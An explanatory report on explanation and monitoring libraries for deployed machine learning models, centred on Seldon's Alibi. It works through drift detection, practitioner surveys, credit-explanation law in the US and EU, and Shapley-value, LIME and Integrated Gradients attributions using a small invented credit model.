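# Explanation and monitoring libraries for production machine learning: what Alibi and its alternatives provide and where they fall short

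## What explanation and monitoring libraries do

Engineers run explanation and monitoring libraries alongside a machine learning model once it is in use. A machine learning model is a function whose parameters come from data. For example, a bank might fit one to its records of past loans and use it to estimate the default risk of each new applicant. A trained model that answers live requests like this is called a *served model*. An explanation library computes an account of why the served model gave a certain output. A monitoring library checks the data passing through the model for signs that its outputs have become unreliable. Alibi, a pair of Python libraries from the London company Seldon Technologies, does both.

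Software teams have long monitored their systems for speed, availability and error rates. A model can go wrong without affecting any of these. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent failures" for faults that raise no software error. The system stays up and returns well-formed answers, but the answers are worse than before. The cause may lie outside the model. For example, customers may change, or another team may alter a database so that a column of monthly incomes now holds annual ones.

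### Why live accuracy is hard to measure

The direct check is to compare each prediction with what happened afterwards. This requires *labels*, meaning the true outcomes, and how soon they arrive depends on the application. The operator of an advertising system sees almost at once whether a user clicked. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) points out that medical image recognition is much harder, because specialists have to label the images by hand, which is slow, and they sometimes disagree. In card fraud, labels arrive after days or weeks, when customers report charges they did not make. In clinical prediction, they can take years. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait between a decision and its label the "blind period".

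An invented credit model, small enough to check by hand, shows the difficulty. It takes two yes/no features, missed payments and high debt, and outputs the probability that the applicant will default. The lender refuses any application with a probability above 0.50.

| Missed payments | High debt | Default risk | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | Accept |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | Accept |
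| Yes | No | 0.30 | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 | Refuse |

High debt adds 0.10 to an applicant's risk if their payment record is clean and 0.50 if they have missed payments. Even this tiny model is awkward to explain, because the effect of high debt depends on the payment record.

The lender learns the outcome for accepted applicants months or years later, but never for refused applicants, because they have no loan to default on. It can therefore eventually test the figures 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 against its own records, but not 0.80, the only figure that leads it to refuse an applicant.

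### Four tasks after deployment

Klaise and colleagues, who all worked at Seldon at the time, divide the work after deployment into four tasks: tracking the model's performance, tracking the incoming data, detecting outliers and drift, and explaining predictions.

When labels are available, tracking performance is mostly arithmetic. The team still has to decide whether to compute accuracy over the model's whole life or over a recent window, and how far accuracy may drop before an alert goes out. Setting that threshold takes knowledge of the business, and a poor choice causes frequent false alarms.

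Without labels, teams track statistics of the inputs and outputs as a proxy for accuracy, such as the mean and median of a numerical feature or the share of yes values in a yes/no feature. But statistics on single features miss changes in how features occur together. Suppose that 20% of the lender's applicants have missed payments and 20% have high debt. If the two are unrelated, 4% of applicants have both and are refused. If a new sales channel then brings in applicants who tend to have both problems, the overlap can rise to 20% while each feature's share stays the same, and the lender refuses five times as many people. Counting refusals would reveal this, and Klaise and colleagues advise tracking a model's outputs as well as its inputs.

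An *outlier* is a single input unlike the model's training data, such as a loan application that gives the applicant's age as 190. Models often perform poorly on outliers while still giving high confidence scores. *Drift* is a change over time in the distribution of inputs or labels, or in the relation between them. Software checks for drift by comparing a recent batch of data with a reference batch, usually the training data, and running a statistical test of whether both could have come from the same distribution. A software component that checks for outliers or drift is called a *detector*.

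A drift detector can raise an alarm when the model is still accurate and can miss a real drop in accuracy. If the share of applicants with high debt doubles but each of the four groups keeps defaulting at its old rate, a detector will flag the change even though the model's risk figures are still right. If applicants with only missed payments start to default 60% of the time rather than 30%, and the mix of applicants stays the same, a detector that checks only inputs will not flag the change, and the lender will keep accepting them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier literature review, likewise notes that tracking error rates catches real drops in performance but needs labels, while comparing data distributions needs no labels but picks up shifts that may be harmless.

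Solozobov tested the harmful case on a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions, injecting drift and simulating blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected the drift in every monitoring window when the input features had shifted, but in none when only the relation between the features and fraud had changed. No test on the inputs can detect a change that leaves the inputs as they were. This limitation matters because fraudsters try to make their transactions look ordinary.

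How much monitoring helps in practice is not well established. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and the other nine evaluated monitoring in live production. NIST, the American standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems in 2025 and heard repeated calls for more guidance on methods (NIST, 2026). A team that adopts one of these libraries gets well-known statistics in tested code, but much less evidence that the alarms will be worth acting on.

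### Kinds of explanation

The credit model needs no explanation software because its four-row table shows everything it does. A model with hundreds of features and thousands of decision trees has no such table, so libraries offer *post-hoc explanations*, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that software computes after training, without changing the model. An *explainer* is the component that takes a model and an input or dataset and returns the explanation.

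A *local explanation* concerns one prediction, such as a particular applicant's refusal. A *global explanation* concerns the model over a whole set of inputs, for example how the predicted risk varies with debt across all of last year's applicants. Alibi's documentation, in Seldon's *Introduction*, organises its explainers by the questions they answer, and three sorts of local explanation come up constantly:

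- A *feature attribution* is a number for each feature, stating its share in the prediction.
- An *anchor* is a rule on a few features that keeps the prediction the same with high probability. In the credit model, "no missed payments" is an anchor for acceptance, because the risk is then 0.10 or 0.20 whatever the applicant's debt.
- A *counterfactual* is a changed input, close to the original, that receives a different prediction. For the refused applicant, the same application without the high debt is one, since its risk is 0.30 and the lender would accept it.

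Explainers also differ in how much access to the model they need. A *black-box method* only needs to send the model inputs and read its outputs. For the refused applicant, it would submit altered versions of the application and record how the predicted risk changes. A *white-box method* needs the model's internals, such as the structure of its decision trees or its gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. According to Seldon, white-box methods are usually faster because they can use these internals.

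Here, "black-box" describes the explainer's access to the model, so a black-box method can explain a model whose every parameter is public. In most writing on machine learning, a "black box" is a model too complicated for people to follow. Klaise and colleagues favoured black-box methods for served models because the people who need the explanation can often only send the model a request, and an explainer can do the same from a separate service.

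### Alibi Explain and Alibi Detect

Seldon released Alibi Explain in May 2019. In a later post, the company said it did so because researchers had published many explanation methods but no standard library gathered the best of them. Seldon's early project page, *Algorithms for monitoring and explaining machine learning models*, said the project aimed to provide reliable reference versions of those methods for tables, text and images, with one consistent interface. It also listed drift detection and algorithmic bias detection as goals. Drift detection ended up in a sister library, and Seldon's current list of methods for Alibi Explain has no dedicated bias detector.

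That sister library is Alibi Detect. Its change log (Seldon, 2022) dates the first version to 19 November 2019, with five outlier detectors and one detector for adversarial inputs, which are inputs deliberately altered to mislead a model. Drift detectors followed on 2 April 2020. Both libraries have grown a good deal since. *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021) described eight explanation algorithms. The Alibi Explain library now has thirteen, along with two scores for how far to trust a prediction and a method for summarising datasets. It was open source until January 2024, when Seldon moved it to a source-available licence that keeps the code public but restricts its use in production (Seldon, 2024).

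Using an explainer takes up to three steps. In the first, *initialize*, the user gives the explainer a prediction function if the method is black-box, or the trained model itself if it is white-box. A prediction function accepts an array of inputs and returns an array of outputs. The second step, *fit*, supplies training data. Some methods, such as anchors for tabular data, require this step, while others, such as basic counterfactuals, do not. In the third, *explain*, the user passes in one or more inputs and the explainer generates explanations.

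The explainer returns an Explanation object with two parts: `meta`, which records how the explainer produced the result, and `data`, which holds the result. Klaise and colleagues demonstrate this with an anchor explainer on measurements of flowers. The `meta` part gives the explainer's name, marks it as black-box and local, and lists its settings, including a required precision of 0.95. The `data` part contains a rule with two conditions, a petal width above 1.80 cm and a sepal width of at most 2.80 cm, along with a precision of 0.98 and a coverage of 0.32. Precision is the estimated share of flowers fitting the rule that receive the same prediction, and coverage is the share of all flowers that fit the rule.

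Keeping the settings with the result makes sense for regulated work. If a rejected applicant complains a year later, the lender can look up which method and parameters produced the explanation, although the record does not establish that the explanation was correct.

Alibi Detect follows a similar pattern, with *predict* in place of *explain*. In the example on Seldon's *Alibi Detect* page, the user initializes an outlier detector with a threshold, fits it to training data and passes in new inputs. The detector returns a score for each input and a prediction of whether it is an outlier. The drift example has no separate fitting step. The user supplies reference data and a significance level, such as 0.05, at the start, and the detector predicts whether a whole batch of new data has drifted. The output again has a `meta` part and a `data` part, which holds the scores, thresholds and predictions.

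### Other libraries

In 2021, Klaise and colleagues, who made Alibi, called it unique in its focus on production use, but they compared it only with other explanation libraries.

SHAP is the best-known package for feature attribution and uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It is only partly an alternative to Alibi, which relies on the SHAP package for its own attributions of this type. Captum explains neural networks built in the PyTorch framework. Captum and Alibi both offer integrated gradients, a white-box attribution method, but Alibi's version works only with TensorFlow, a competing framework. Microsoft's InterpretML combines post-hoc explainers with models simple enough for people to read directly. IBM's AIX360 came closest to Alibi's range in the 2021 comparison.

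For monitoring, PyOD offers a large collection of outlier detectors. Evidently produces reports and automated tests on data quality, drift and model performance. NannyML uses the probabilities that a model outputs to estimate its accuracy before the true outcomes are known. Solozobov objects that those probabilities become unreliable when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and that the estimate is then typically too high. TrustyAI, an open-source project backed by Red Hat, is the closest to Alibi in scope, with explanation, fairness and drift tools for served models.

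## Who needs explanations of a deployed model, and for what

A lender can use one of these libraries to produce attributions, anchors and counterfactuals for its decisions. Which of these is useful depends on the reader's question, which differs between an engineer fixing the model, an auditor checking it, a loan officer deciding whether to follow it and an applicant who was refused a loan. Researchers have asked the people who build such systems what they use explanations for, and several laws require explanations for particular readers.

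### What practitioners report

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people in some thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other thirty or so described how their organisations used them. Neither group was a random sample. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation and monitoring software, led the first set of interviews. Most organisations in the second set belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit where three of the researchers held positions.

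Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployed uses of explanations, most of them for engineers. Five helped engineers check and debug models before release, and three served domain experts (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators). None served the people affected by the decisions. Feature attribution was the most common technique, usually with Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP. The study concentrated on local explanations, and nobody in it reported deploying a global one.

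One company in the study wanted to recognise drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers trained one detector for smiling and another for raised cheeks, and found that the cheek detector relied on the mouth, because the two movements usually occur together. Engineers can act on that discovery, but drivers have little use for it.

Organisations kept explanations in-house for several reasons. They generally judged explanations against the opinion of domain experts, who often disagreed with the software's output. Some explanations took too long to compute. An insurer hoped to show drivers how it had priced similar drivers in its training data, but the calculation was slow and tended to return highly unusual drivers instead. Some organisations also worried that detailed explanations would leak private data.

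More recently, for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. They recruited eight participants through their own contacts and six through referrals. The most common complaint, from ten participants, was that they had trouble explaining models to non-technical people. Seven complained that there were no standard approaches. For technical and legal colleagues, data scientists might use SHAP or LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around a single input. They had no standard method for end users, so they built custom dashboards, drew plots or explained the models in meetings. Four participants said that law or regulation drove their need for explanations.

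In the newest survey, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of post-hoc explanation about a recent project, allowing several answers to each question. Their paper at the machine learning conference ICML, *Position*, argues that the field produces too many methods and too few clear goals.

| Question | Answers, out of 34 respondents |
|---|---|
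| What was the goal? | Understand patterns in data 20, increase trust 20, debug or improve the model 18, comply with regulations 3 |
| Who was the audience? | Machine learning researchers and practitioners 21, other domain experts 17, non-experts 10 |
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented 18, popular 16, backed by rigorous research 10, friendly interface for end users 8 |
| What got in the way? | Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality 15, explaining results to end users 15, fitting the method into existing work 13, computing resources or data 10, choosing parameters 9, choosing a method 8, finding an off-the-shelf implementation 4 |
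| Did it help? | Significantly 15, moderately 11, slightly 5, not at all 1, not applicable 2 |

Feature attribution was again the most common approach. Twenty-four respondents used it, and between them they named 16 different techniques. Nine used counterfactuals.

Only four of the 34 had trouble finding ready-made software, so libraries like Alibi seem to have largely solved that problem. Far more people did not know whether the software's output was any good. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of them assumed they were because the explanations matched what they expected. Matching expectations is a poor test, since one reason to explain a model is to find out whether it has learned something unexpected. How people choose methods also gives library developers a good deal of influence. If more people pick a method for its documentation than for the research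 behind it, many will use a method that is well documented but unreliable.

The favourable ratings in the last row call for some caution. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Most respondents were also academics, with 24 working at universities and only six in industry. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), about 73% of 15 people who worked on language software in industry and academia reported low satisfaction with current explanation methods. The two results may both be right, because text is harder to explain than tables in some respects, and people can find a method useful but still be dissatisfied with it. Both samples are too small to establish whether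 this is so.

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. The studies cover fairness, privacy and other topics as well as explanation. In studies from before 2022, practitioners often improvised explanations without guidance or organisational support. Since 2023, researchers have more often found companies with explicit goals for explainability, internal audits, and teams that adapt SHAP and LIME output to particular readers.

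It is less clear whether this is settled practice. One study that Deng and colleagues cite as evidence of formalised practices, by Habiba and colleagues, appears to draw on the same interviews in which half the participants complained that standard approaches were lacking. Companies may now expect their teams to explain models without having agreed on how to do it. The review also found that misuse persists. In a 2020 study, data scientists put too much trust in visualisations they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious model behaviour. Several studies from 2023 to 2025 reported the same pattern.

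These studies agree that technical staff are the main audience, that feature attribution is the main method and that explaining a model to outsiders is hard. The ICML survey suggests that domain experts have become a common audience too. The studies differ on how much the law matters. Only three of the 34 mostly academic respondents mentioned compliance, while four of Habiba's 14 practitioners did, and the financial firms in the 2020 study had to put every model through an internal audit.

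These studies don't support precise percentages for industry as a whole. The four smaller ones cover fewer than 120 people in total, whom the researchers found largely through contacts, memberships and referrals. The review is broader, with 161 studies, but 106 of them used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they mostly record what practitioners say they do. All of this research is about people who build or study the systems. It includes no interviews with people affected by them, such as refused loan applicants, so their needs have to be inferred from practitioners' impressions and from the law.

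### What each reader needs

| Reader | Question | Useful output |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Why does the model fail on these inputs? | Attributions for wrong predictions, and drift figures that take account of each feature's influence |
| Model auditor | Does the model behave sensibly over its whole range? | Global explanations, sensitivity tests and performance records |
| Decision-maker | Should I follow this prediction? | The main factors in the case, and a warning if the input is unusual |
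| Affected person | Why did this happen, are my data right, and what could I change? | Specific reasons in plain words, the data behind them, and a realistic counterfactual |

Engineers want explanation and monitoring to work together. One organisation told Bhatt and colleagues that it could already compute how much each feature was drifting, but wanted to cross-reference this with which features affected the model most. In the credit model from the previous section, a rise in debt matters much more among applicants with missed payments, and a drift figure for debt alone would not show whether the rise came from those applicants. With Alibi, the team has to combine the results of the two libraries itself.

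An auditor has to judge the whole model. Finance data scientists in Bhatt's study wanted sensitivity analysis, in which a tester changes an input slightly and measures how much the output changes. An unexpectedly large change can mean that the model is unstable. An auditor can see from the four-row table of the credit model that high debt raises the output for an applicant with missed payments from 0.30 to 0.80. An explanation of one accepted applicant with a clean record might never reveal that. Even so, the explanations in use were local. One firm that explained credit models for banks had risk analysts review Shapley values before launch, and it planned to average those values over groups of applicants to get a wider view.

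The loan officer must decide a particular case and may be able to overrule the model. A short list of factors can expose an obvious error, such as a high predicted risk based on a mistyped income. But Moshkovitz and colleagues note that someone who only wants to know whether to rely on an output may not need an explanation that is faithful to the model. An outlier warning may serve that person better than an attribution. Habiba and colleagues describe earlier research in which doctors, other health professionals and policymakers strongly preferred to question a model in ordinary language. An Explanation object full of arrays doesn't let them do that. Experiments are needed to show whether any of these outputs leads to better decisions.

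Percentages can be nearly useless to a refused applicant. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, the credit firm's method could report that age decided 55% of the outcome. Applicants cannot change their age, and the figure does not show what the decision would have been at a different age. A counterfactual is easier to understand, but an unrestricted search might return one that requires the applicant to become younger. One organisation in the study wanted to find errors in applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, and show people how to correct them. It let domain experts limit the changes the software could propose.

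### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation has no exemption for complicated models, so a lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone cannot comply.

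A list of feature attributions comes close to what this duty requires. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must relate to factors that the scoring system actually used, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. A lender could therefore describe in plain words the few features that most raised the applicant's risk. The notice must give the actual reasons, so the list must be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes.

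Choosing whom to compare the applicant with is harder. The commentary accepts more than one method. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for those who only just passed, or for all applicants. In the credit model, the accepted applicants closest to the cut-off have missed payments but low debt. The refused applicant differs from them only in debt, so the lender would give high debt as the sole reason. Most applicants have neither problem, so if the lender compared the refused applicant with all applicants, it would give both missed payments and high debt as reasons.

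Both answers are true and both follow an accepted method, although the commentary was written for simpler scoring systems, where each factor earns its own points. Users of an attribution library make the same choice when they select the *background data*, the reference inputs that stand in for features treated as absent. If a lender accepts whatever background data an engineer happened to load, that engineer may be deciding which reasons customers receive.

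### Bank model-risk guidance

The financial firms in Bhatt's study considered SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that American regulators issued in 2011, when they audited their models. The three federal banking regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) supersedes SR 11-7. The OCC, which supervises national banks, withdrew its matching bulletin in *Model Risk Management* (2026), and also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, announced the same revision in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

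The new guidance covers the development, validation, monitoring and governance of models. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they excluded generative and agentic AI from its scope. It sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, so it is better read as a description of good practice than as a legal duty to explain. Regulation B, which covers the reasons a lender gives to an applicant, remains binding.

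Attributions address only part of what the guidance describes. They can help a validator judge a model's "conceptual soundness", for example by showing that a credit model relies heavily on a feature with no sensible connection to repayment. The guidance also covers ongoing monitoring and outcome analysis. A drift detector helps with monitoring, within the limits the previous section described. Outcome analysis needs borrowers' repayment records, which no explainer can supply.

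### The GDPR and the 2025 ruling

Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that concern them. The right applies at least to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The right may therefore still apply when an employee of the lender signs the refusal.

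The Court's judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22 gave much more detail about what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company cannot meet this duty by providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and the complexity of the process does not excuse it from explaining. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

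The Court also suggested that an adequate answer might tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual. The lender in the running example could write, "With low debt, your estimated risk would have been 0.30, and we would have accepted you." It could add that a clean payment record would also have been enough, lowering the estimated risk to 0.20.

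A bare list of attributions would probably not meet this duty. It would show which data counted and roughly how much, but the applicant would not learn from it that fixing either problem was enough, and raw scores mean little to most people. A counterfactual alone is incomplete too, because it does not describe the procedure the lender applied. The lender would be safest naming the data, explaining in plain words how they counted, and giving one or two realistic changes that would have reversed the decision. The Court did not prescribe a technique, so this is a judgement about what fits the ruling.

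### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those used to detect financial fraud.

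Article 86 covers some cases that the GDPR may not, because the decision need not be fully automated. It can apply, for example, when a loan officer considers a model's score but still makes a real choice. It does not apply where EU law already provides the same right.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right in December 2026. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties of their makers and users, including the duty to build systems whose output users can interpret. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses.

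Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment does not change it or list it among the postponed parts. The updated text of *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation is already in force.

But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. A lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have explicitly postponed the article if they had wanted to. The amending regulation does not settle whether applicants have the right before December 2027.

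The right may not apply to many existing models even after that date. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For now, a refused borrower in the EU has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

When Article 86 does apply, a list of feature attributions will not satisfy it. Attributions could account for the credit model's estimate of 0.80, but they leave out the lender's rule of refusing anyone above 0.50 and whether a loan officer reviewed the case and could have decided otherwise. An explainer has access only to a model and its inputs, so the lender has to record the cut-off, any other rules it applied and what its staff did with the score.

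## Attributing a prediction to its input features

In the credit model, missed payments and high debt together make the refused applicant's risk 0.70 higher than that of an applicant with neither problem, and a feature attribution has to divide that 0.70 between them. The obvious method is to start from the applicant with neither problem, add one problem at a time and record how much the risk rises, but the result depends on which problem is added first. High debt adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second.

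SHAP treats features as players in a game and averages each one's contribution over every order in which they could join, a rule the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. High debt adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its share is 0.30. Missed payments add 0.20 if they come first and 0.60 if they come second, so their share is 0.40. The two shares add up to the whole 0.70.

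### The Shapley value

For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, where |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are known. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S, and the first is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the only such sets are the empty set and the set containing the other feature, and each has a weight of one half.

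In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP and argued for using Shapley values. They proved that, among methods that express a prediction as a starting value plus one amount per feature, only Shapley values have three properties at once: the starting value and the amounts add up to the prediction; an absent feature gets zero; and a feature's amount does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

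The proof takes v as given, and choosing v is the hard part. Few models accept an application without a debt figure, so an explainer has to fill one in.

### Choosing background data

The usual method fills the blanks with values from background data and averages the resulting predictions. Suppose each problem is present in half of the background applicants and the two are unrelated.

| Known about the applicant | Risks averaged | v(S) |
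|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Missed payments | 0.30, 0.80 | 0.55 |
| High debt | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

High debt adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.20. Missed payments add 0.20 if they come first and 0.30 if they come second, so their attribution is 0.25. The two attributions sum to 0.45, the difference between the applicant's 0.80 and the average of 0.35.

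The same applicant gets different attributions with other background data:

| Background data | Starting risk | Missed payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with neither problem | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| All four groups equally | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Applicants with missed payments and low debt | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row corresponds to the Regulation B comparison with the accepted applicants nearest the cut-off. They all have missed payments too, so that feature gets an attribution of zero. All three rows are correct, and each explains why the applicant's risk is 0.80 rather than that row's starting risk. The starting risk may not be a natural point of comparison. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) observes that an average prediction may belong to no possible input, and in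 the credit model no applicant has a risk of 0.35.

Users can easily make this choice by accident. Seldon's example code fits the explainer to the first 100 rows of the training data. That is fine for a demonstration, but a lender that copied the code and used a file sorted by date would compare every applicant with its 100 earliest customers.

### KernelSHAP

The formula covers every combination of features, and 30 features have more than a billion combinations. KernelSHAP, a black-box method that Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, estimates the values from a sample of them:

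1. Choose a set of features, called a coalition, to keep at the applicant's values.
2. Fill in the other features from each row of background data, and average the model's predictions.
3. Repeat this for many coalitions.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts those averages from which features each coalition kept. The coefficients are the attributions.

The weights make the regression produce Shapley values. A coalition of s features out of n has the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a coalition of two has 0.125. The smallest and largest coalitions get the most weight because they show what a feature does almost alone or when almost everything else is present. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the software makes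 the regression match them exactly.

In the credit model with all four groups as background data, the regression must have an intercept of 0.35 and two coefficients that sum to 0.45. A coefficient of 0.20 for missed payments would exactly fit the coalition that keeps only that feature, and a coefficient of 0.15 for high debt would exactly fit the coalition that keeps only high debt. Together, these fall 0.10 short of the required sum. Both coalitions have the same weight, so the best fit adds 0.05 to each coefficient. This gives 0.25 for missed payments and 0.20 for high debt, the same Shapley values as before.

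When there are many features, KernelSHAP samples the coalitions, so its result is only an estimate. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees and found that it needed fewer model calls than an older sampling method to reach the same accuracy. But explaining one decision with 1,000 coalitions and 100 background rows still takes 100,000 predictions, which is a heavy computing load to run alongside a live model.

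### TreeSHAP

For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids sampling coalitions. A tree puts each input through a series of yes/no tests that ends at a leaf, which holds a prediction. Whether an input reaches a given leaf depends only on the few features tested on the way there, so the algorithm can compute that leaf's contribution to all coalitions together. According to Seldon, for a model with T trees, L leaves, depth D and M features, handling each coalition separately takes time proportional to T × L × 2^M, while TreeSHAP takes time proportional to T × L × D². With 30 features and trees six levels deep, 2^M is about a billion and D² is 36.

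TreeSHAP has two versions. *Interventional* TreeSHAP fills in absent features from background rows, as KernelSHAP does, but gives the exact answer for those rows. *Path-dependent* TreeSHAP needs no background data. When it reaches a test on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. Sources disagree about what this version estimates. Seldon describes it as an approximation to the interventional version, while Kumar and colleagues class it with methods that account for relations between features. The two descriptions agree when features are unrelated, but neither is quite right when features are correlated, as a worked case below shows.

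### LIME

LIME, from 2016, is also a black-box method. It generates altered versions of the input, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those predictions, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The fit minimises the weighted error plus a penalty for complexity, and the coefficients serve as attributions. Seldon recounts a well-known demonstration in which LIME's developers trained a classifier on hand-picked photographs where only the wolves had snow behind them. The attributions showed that the classifier mistook huskies for wolves because of the snow.

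LIME's result depends on how the user defines "close". If LIME queried the four combinations in the credit model once each and weighted them equally, the best linear fit would give 0.40 for missed payments and 0.30 for high debt. If each changed feature halved a combination's weight, the figures would be about 0.47 and 0.37. The two fits would put the applicant's risk at 0.70 and 0.76 respectively, while the credit model's output is 0.80. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's developers chose the weights by judgement, so the attributions need not add up to the prediction. KernelSHAP is in effect LIME with weights that guarantee they do.

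### Integrated Gradients

Neural networks provide gradients, which allow another approach. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a reference input, the *baseline*, to the input under explanation, and adds up how much each feature changes the output along the way. With x as the input, x′ as the baseline and f as the model, feature i receives:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

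Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i at each point on the line. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over points on the line and multiplying by the total change in the feature. The attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.

The method needs a model that is defined for input values between no and yes. One smooth function that reproduces all four risks is 0.10 + 0.20m + 0.10d + 0.40md, where m (missed payments) and d (debt) run from 0 (no problem) to 1 (problem present). Along the straight line from a baseline with neither problem to a case with both, m and d both equal α, which runs from 0 to 1. The gradient for missed payments is 0.20 + 0.40α, which averages 0.40, and the gradient for debt is 0.10 + 0.40α, which averages 0.30. These averages equal the Shapley values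 for the same baseline.

The match depends on how the model behaves between the real cases. If the last term were 0.40m²d, each actual applicant's risk would stay the same, but the attributions would be about 0.47 and 0.23. The explanation is affected by the model's output for inputs that no applicant has, such as half a record of missed payments. This is less of a problem for features that vary continuously, such as income.

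The baseline matters as much as background data does for SHAP. A feature equal to its baseline value always receives zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. Seldon recommends a baseline that represents a blank state, such as an all-black image for handwritten digits or the average of each column for numerical tables. It warns against a black baseline for a classifier that distinguishes day from night, because black pixels are evidence of night and the method could give them no credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other proposed paths, including some that adapt to the model and some that go from a blurred image to a sharp one.

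Alibi covers these methods unevenly:

| Method | Access to the model | Main choice for the user | In Alibi |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Black-box | Background data and number of coalitions | Wraps the SHAP package |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Tree structure | Background data | Wraps the SHAP package |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Tree structure and training counts | None of these | Wraps the SHAP package |
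| LIME | Black-box | Which altered inputs to use and how to weight them | Absent |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Baseline | Own version, TensorFlow only |

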